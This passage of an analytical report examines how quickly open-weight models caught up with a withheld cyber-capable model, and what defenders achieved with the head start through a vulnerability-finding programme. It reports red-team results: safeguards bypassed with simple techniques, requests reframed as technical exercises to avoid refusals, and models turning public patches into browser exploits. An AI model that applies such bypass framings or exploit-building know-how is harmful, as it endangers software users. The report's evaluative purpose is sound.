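The delay may have been close to zero for finding flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This does not prove that the small models could have found the flaws unaided, because recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already picked out the relevant code. But Epoch AI also concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them in this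 area mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

### How testers measure capability lag

Capability lag is the time between one model reaching a level of ability and a model of a specified kind matching it. To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, testers give an open model and a series of older closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the most similar score, and subtract its release date from the open model's.

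AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and frontier models in July 2026 on 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest, while the hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. But on the 32-step company network test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

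AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few network simulations. A model may also stall in a simulation because it plans badly over a long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

In October, Epoch AI used its cyber index to estimate that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on that index. The lag is shorter for AI abilities in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

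Different tests can give different lags for the same model. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept out of training data. Public tests may overstate the ability of open models, because developers can train on similar questions or choose which results to advertise.

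Sudden improvements in the leading models make the lag harder to define. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and a much better one scores 70 in April. An open model that scores 69 in August has matched only the February model, so its lag is six months. With one more point, it would match the April model and its lag would be four months. A tester who drew a smooth line through the closed models' scores would give both results nearly the same lag.

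Mythos Preview was a sudden improvement of this kind, so AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Has a downloadable model matched Mythos Preview?

Open-weight models quickly got better at writing exploits over the summer. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out at the end of July, scored 32%. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

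The last comparison is not exact, because Z.ai ran its own test and small differences in set-up can change the score by several points. For example, Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview on the Chrome engine is 9.90 steps out of 16, or 62%, almost five points above CAISI's result for the same model. GLM-5.3 could therefore be anywhere from about level with Mythos Preview to clearly behind it.

Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the models were equally capable, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym a test on which the best models already score about as high as they can.

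Outside testers disagreed about how close GLM-5.3 had come to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers wrote in late September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), in the trade press, was more careful and reported only that GLM-5.3 came near. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

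Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag does not settle the matter either. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but counting back from October, when the estimate was made, gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced it. All this evidence most likely means that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview without quite matching it.

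The evidence is stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models had done about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI had earlier found Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview about equally capable, so by this measure a downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview by November.

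The new networks were also more realistic than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that one ran antivirus software on every machine and followed standard security guidance. A successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

These networks test whether a model can carry out a long attack, but Mythos Preview's clearest lead over other models was in writing exploits for difficult targets such as browsers. It is less certain that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up in writing such exploits, though Moonshot's early results suggested it might be better at this than GLM-5.3.

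The seven-month lag is at the long end of AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months. Counted from 7 April, that range would have put the first comparable open model between early August and early November. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. At least one open-weight developer had one five months after that prediction.

### Were the later suppliers less careful?

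OpenAI supplied GPT-5.5 much as Anthropic supplied Fable 5, as a hosted service with safeguards it could update. Classifiers do not protect a downloaded model, but an open-weight developer can still decide what the model learns, teach it to refuse harmful requests, and test it before publishing the weights.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a publicly available jailbreak.

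The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks when CAISI asked it to build exploits as a technical exercise, without mentioning a crime. Refusals based on stated intent stop only attackers who are careless enough to state it.

CAISI's results are also for the model as Z.ai published it, before anyone had trained it to stop refusing requests. Z.ai later published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify a model and sell the result, so attackers might not have to make the changes themselves.

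Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 than it apparently had with GLM-5.2, for which it published no safety framework. It launched the new model in August but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. The staged release was brief and, unlike Anthropic's, had a fairly definite end. It left little time to improve the safeguards, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were released, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

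The safeguards that came with GLM-5.3 were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was testing a competitor's model, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study the gap between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model turned fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six successive versions, for about $1,000 each. No provider's safeguards intervened, including those on Z.ai's own service. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but it was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

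These figures can make such attacks sound easier than they are. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox project, including preparation, and about as much on Chrome without producing a successful attack. They also told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a flaw the attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of cyberattacks by removing material about them from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

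The effect could be larger for long attacks. If an attack required ten tasks in a row, each as hard as those in the test, the chance of completing all ten would fall from 37% to 12%. But real attackers can retry a failed step, and AISI found that the published model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on its simulated networks.

Unlike a classifier, leaving material out of the training data still offers protection after someone downloads the weights. An attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes more work than switching off a classifier. But the model can still work out attacks from its general knowledge of programming, so a developer may be unable to remove much hacking ability without also making the model worse at ordinary software work.

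Moonshot does not seem to have combined this measure with effective refusals. Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even though AISI used Moonshot's hosted service, where the company could have added safeguards. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off to measure what the model could do, but did not need to arrange this for Kimi.

Critics of withholding were therefore right that less careful suppliers would follow. The open-weight developers took some precautions, but none that would prevent a moderately competent person from using their models for an attack. Governments also have less power over open-weight models. The US suspended Fable 5 within three days of its release, but nobody can recall GLM-5.3 from the people who have downloaded it. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models do not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

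### Did withholding cause the spread?

Less careful suppliers followed, but that does not show that withholding caused their releases. Z.ai would almost certainly have published GLM-5.3 in August even if Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to everyone in April. It had already published the weights of GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 in the nine months to June. OpenAI's release is even harder to attribute to Anthropic's decision, because a company cannot train and test a model like GPT-5.5 in 16 days.

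Independent progress explains GPT-5.5's hacking ability well. AISI considers such ability largely a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Every leading developer wants these improvements for commercial reasons. Before it tested Mythos Preview, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend. Two companies made the same kind of jump within weeks, which suggests they had been working along similar lines for some time.

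Independent progress explains the open models' timing less fully. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, so closed models improving at the old rate would have reached its level in November 2026. Open models trailing them by another six months would have reached it in about May 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached it in November 2026, six months early.

That calculation is rough because it combines Epoch AI's index with AISI's simulated networks. If Mythos Preview was only three months ahead of the trend (the low end of Epoch AI's range) and open models trail by four months, the expected date becomes November. Ordinary progress could be just enough to explain Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the whole field may also have sped up, or open developers may have had help.

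Z.ai and Moonshot could have been helped by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. They could not have distilled Mythos Preview through an ordinary account, because Anthropic did not sell ordinary accounts access to it. They could have used public models such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and later Fable 5. However, Fable 5 had a classifier against distillation and passed flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. It is not publicly known how much, if any, of either Chinese model's hacking ability came from distillation.

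If distillation was important, withholding may have achieved more than the delay formula measures. From April onwards, a public Mythos Preview would have given rivals a better model to copy, and they might have caught up sooner. The formula treats the rival's release date as fixed, but withholding a model may postpone it.

Anthropic's announcement may also have encouraged rivals. They learned from it that a large improvement in exploit writing was possible and that governments and large companies cared about it. Z.ai's behaviour fits this explanation. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2 in June. Two months later, Z.ai made GLM-5.3's hacking ability a main selling point and compared the model with Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 also scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which looks more like the result of deliberate effort than a by-product of general progress.

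A public release would also have encouraged rivals, and it would have given them a model to study. Only secrecy could have avoided this, and Anthropic could hardly have kept the model secret while supplying it to more than 50 organisations. If withholding the model encouraged rivals any further, it did so by suggesting that the capability was too dangerous to sell, which is good publicity for a competitor willing to release it for free.

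Withholding probably had more effect on which products people used. A security team that could not get Mythos Preview in April had reason to try GPT-5.5, and later GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.ai appealed to such customers when it launched GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offering to scan open-source projects for flaws. But safeguards can also drive away legitimate users, as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 in July showed, so Anthropic might have lost some customers even if it had released Mythos Preview with strict filters.

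Researchers could estimate how many users moved because of withholding by asking security companies that were refused access to Mythos Preview which model they used instead, and whether they returned to Claude after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For suppliers, they could check dated internal plans from Z.ai. If the company decided before 7 April to train GLM-5.3 for cyber work, Anthropic's announcement did not cause that decision. Without such evidence, the safest conclusion is that the capability would have spread anyway, as image generation did after Stable Diffusion, and that Anthropic's decision mainly affected the timing and some of the customers.

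Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the timing mattered much. He considers GLM-5.3 the model that reached Mythos's level, and he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. He inferred that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have increased cyberattacks without causing a disaster. By 30 October, after a series of serious flaws in widely used software became known, he was less comfortable with that view but still largely held it (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

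Even if September was as quiet as he thought, that is weak evidence that an April release would have been harmless. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, Anthropic's partners had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Attackers with the same ability in April would have faced software that nobody had yet searched in this way.

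## What defenders did with the extra time

Defenders need a head start because they have more steps to complete than attackers, and a fix protects users only once they install it. Suppose defenders need two days to find a flaw, two weeks to confirm and report it, two weeks to fix it, and four weeks to get the fix onto most users' machines. That takes 58 days in total, while an attacker with the same model might have a working attack in four. If both sides get the model on the same day, users are exposed for nearly eight weeks. If attackers get it almost five months later, as they did if GLM-5.3 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, most users are already safe from any flaw that defenders found in roughly the first 12 weeks. A delay of 63 days, the wait for Fable 5, would have protected most users only from flaws found in about the first ten days.

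Software maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a single flaw before its finder publishes the details. This calculation is also optimistic, because it leaves out any time a flaw spends waiting between steps.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing's 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them and the more than 40 other organisations up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

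The best-documented results are from Firefox. Mozilla used the public model Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws that it fixed in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 that it fixed in Firefox 150, according to *The zero-days are numbered*. HEAL Security reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla could work this fast because it has paid engineers who know the code, and Firefox updates itself on most users' computers.

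Work on open-source software moved much more slowly. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported what it found to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early totals on a security mailing list. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviewed the totals nearly five months after the launch, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November.

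| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Nearly five months in | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers patched about 530. The number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if nobody reported any more flaws.

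Candidates wait in another queue before that one. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers just 1,862 flaws that had been through this review. It had sent another 3,225 without an independent check, partly because some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings. At least 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by those firms nor sent to maintainers.

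In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average almost certainly left out flaws that had not yet been patched. Even allowing for reports that Anthropic later withdrew, several hundred of the flaws it had reported by 22 May were apparently still unpatched in November, long after the usual 90 days.

Some maintainers, already under strain before Glasswing started, asked Anthropic to slow down. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, as saying around the time of the launch that he was spending "hours per day" on security reports, many of them really good. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, had noticed the same improvement about a month earlier, when AI-written reports stopped being obvious rubbish.

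Who owned the code affected how many flaws were patched. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's scanning product and the public model Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Open-source maintainers, working from a stronger model's reports, had patched less than a third as many by November. Better access to Mythos Preview would not have helped those maintainers much, because they had too few people to check and write fixes.

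### Which totals outsiders can check

Nobody outside the programme can check the most widely quoted figure, the partners' 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic did not list the flaws or say how many the partners had fixed. Publishing the details early would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them secret but not to withhold a count of fixes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's answer to questions about the data was "trust us".

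The severity ratings are also doubtful. Garrity found that, among open-source flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, their 10,000 serious flaws might be closer to 6,000. Mozilla's figures suggest a smaller correction, since Mozilla rated two-thirds of its flaws high severity.

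Anthropic has made the open-source findings easier to check by publishing a ledger. Each entry contains a hash, a string of characters computed from the description of a flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches. This prevents Anthropic from changing a finding later, but it does not prove that an unpublished finding is real.

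Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic's own summary listed 421. The ledger also had more withdrawn entries than fixed ones, which made him doubt the claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat his count. Stenberg's experience with curl also raises doubt about the 90% claim. Of Mythos Preview's five findings there, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a security flaw.

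Public evidence supports some of the successes. Willison traced one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, to a fix dated 25 March and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Dozens of other flaws now have public records that name the software and describe the fault.

### Who got early access

All 12 launch partners are American, and most are very large. They could already afford good security teams, while a regional hospital or a small European software company had to wait for access. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so early access may have helped them compete with foreign companies.

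A fix to shared software such as Windows or Linux protects users everywhere, but many organisations also depend on programs that only they or a small supplier maintain.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising organisations by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it again favours large ones. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

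To help open-source maintainers, the developer donated $4 million to the Apache Software Foundation and two security projects at the Linux Foundation, and let maintainers apply for access to its models. If the whole donation were spent on handling the developer's reports, it would come to less than $800 for each flaw reported by November.

OpenAI accepted applications to its rival scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, from the start. It describes the scheme as "an identity and trust-based framework". The scheme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has two levels. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue. Only businesses can normally get Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's guide from late November.

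| OpenAI model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Normal safeguards, except inside an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Not available | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not available | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

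According to OpenAI's troubleshooting advice, individuals must prove their identity and protect their accounts with a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the model. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security for others. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

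An unpaid maintainer anywhere OpenAI operates could apply for a model with fewer refusals, which Glasswing did not offer at its launch. But the newest models are the hardest to get, so a volunteer who maintains critical software alone would have weaker tools than a bank. The two companies' schemes became more alike in October, when Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

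### Why publishing a fix is not the end

Attackers can learn where a flaw is from its published fix, before most users have installed that fix. Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could turn such fixes into working attacks, and the model succeeded with 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows.

By autumn, people no longer needed a restricted model to attack a browser. Epoch AI showed this with $1,000 attacks on six Firefox versions using GLM-5.3, a downloadable model. Ament and colleagues report that loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Each attack took under two days, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which leaves several days in which such an attack could work.

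This makes the timing of Glasswing's fixes more important than their number. When Mozilla published 271 fixes in April, very few attackers had a model that could turn them into attacks. Most Firefox users would have installed them by the time GLM-5.3 was available. Fixes that maintainers publish now give attackers hints they can easily use, so clearing the backlog of unpatched flaws will be more dangerous than it would have been in the summer.

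A real emergency in October tested how quickly a fix could spread. It involved two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Researchers had noticed the flaws in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed in the code (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 the security team Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how to use them to take over a server. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which spent months helping the biggest web hosts prepare before the public release.

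That gave selected defenders a head start, much like Glasswing's, and it mostly worked. Word leaked on 20 October and the fixes came out the next day. Many sites went offline as a precaution. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026), an administrator, describes updating more than 300 websites in 24 hours. By late October attackers had used the flaws, but the mass attacks many people expected had not happened (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

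However, Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Someone had either learned of the secret flaws or found them independently.

Old and embedded copies of PHP were the hardest to fix. The foundation no longer supported version 8.1 or earlier, and offered only limited fixes for three of those versions. On 25 October attackers took control of 25 servers running a manufacturer's firewall software, which contained PHP 8.0. Three of the servers were in a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The owner of such a firewall probably has to wait for the manufacturer to update it. Investigators found signs that the attackers had used AI, including a hacking tool set up to work with DeepSeek and Kimi models.

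Updating once was not enough either, because another flaw reopened a similar route into PHP in November, as Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

The PHP bugs also show that low severity ratings can be wrong. People had judged these bugs harmless until someone found a way to exploit them. Maintainers who mark down one of Claude's findings may be making the same mistake, even though they usually know their software better than the model does.

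### Did the head start reduce harm?

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start before malicious users had similar models. That is true for Firefox, and probably for other products with large engineering teams and automatic updates. It is much less true for open-source software. By the time GLM-5.3 became downloadable, maintainers had patched about 420 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Withholding Mythos-level capability for another month might have added only 100 more. A developer argued on jyn.dev in September that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

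A count of fixes is also a poor measure of harm prevented, because a fix prevents an attack only if somebody would have found and used the flaw. Suppose attackers would have found one in ten of the flaws Anthropic reported. The 629 patches would then have closed about 63 of the flaws that attackers would have found and left roughly 450 of them open. Nobody knows the real proportion. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them, so different people sometimes find the same flaws.

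The absence of a disaster is weak evidence in either direction. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted to the PHP emergency. Whittaker thought the early work with hosts had helped, but also that the flaws were hard to exploit and people had been lucky. The same three explanations could also account for a quiet summer after Mythos Preview.

A comparison with similar software outside the programme would be better evidence. Researchers could pair projects that Glasswing scanned with others of the same age, size, language and number of maintainers. They could then run one model on the April and November versions of each and count the serious flaws that remained. If the number fell much faster in the scanned projects, the programme had made them safer. Comparing how many fixes each group published would be misleading, because a project that nobody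 has searched has few known flaws to fix.

Records from decoy servers could also help show what happened to the flaws found while access was restricted. Amazon caught the early PHP attack with such a server, which records what attackers try. Researchers could match these records against Anthropic's ledger. If attackers keep trying flaws that defenders had fixed before late August, and fail on updated machines, the head start probably prevented some break-ins. If they succeed with flaws that Anthropic had reported in May and nobody had patched, the time was wasted. Attacks on flaws missing from the ledger would mean the search had overlooked them. Anthropic would have to reveal which entries match, but secrecy no longer protects anyone from flaws that attackers are already using.
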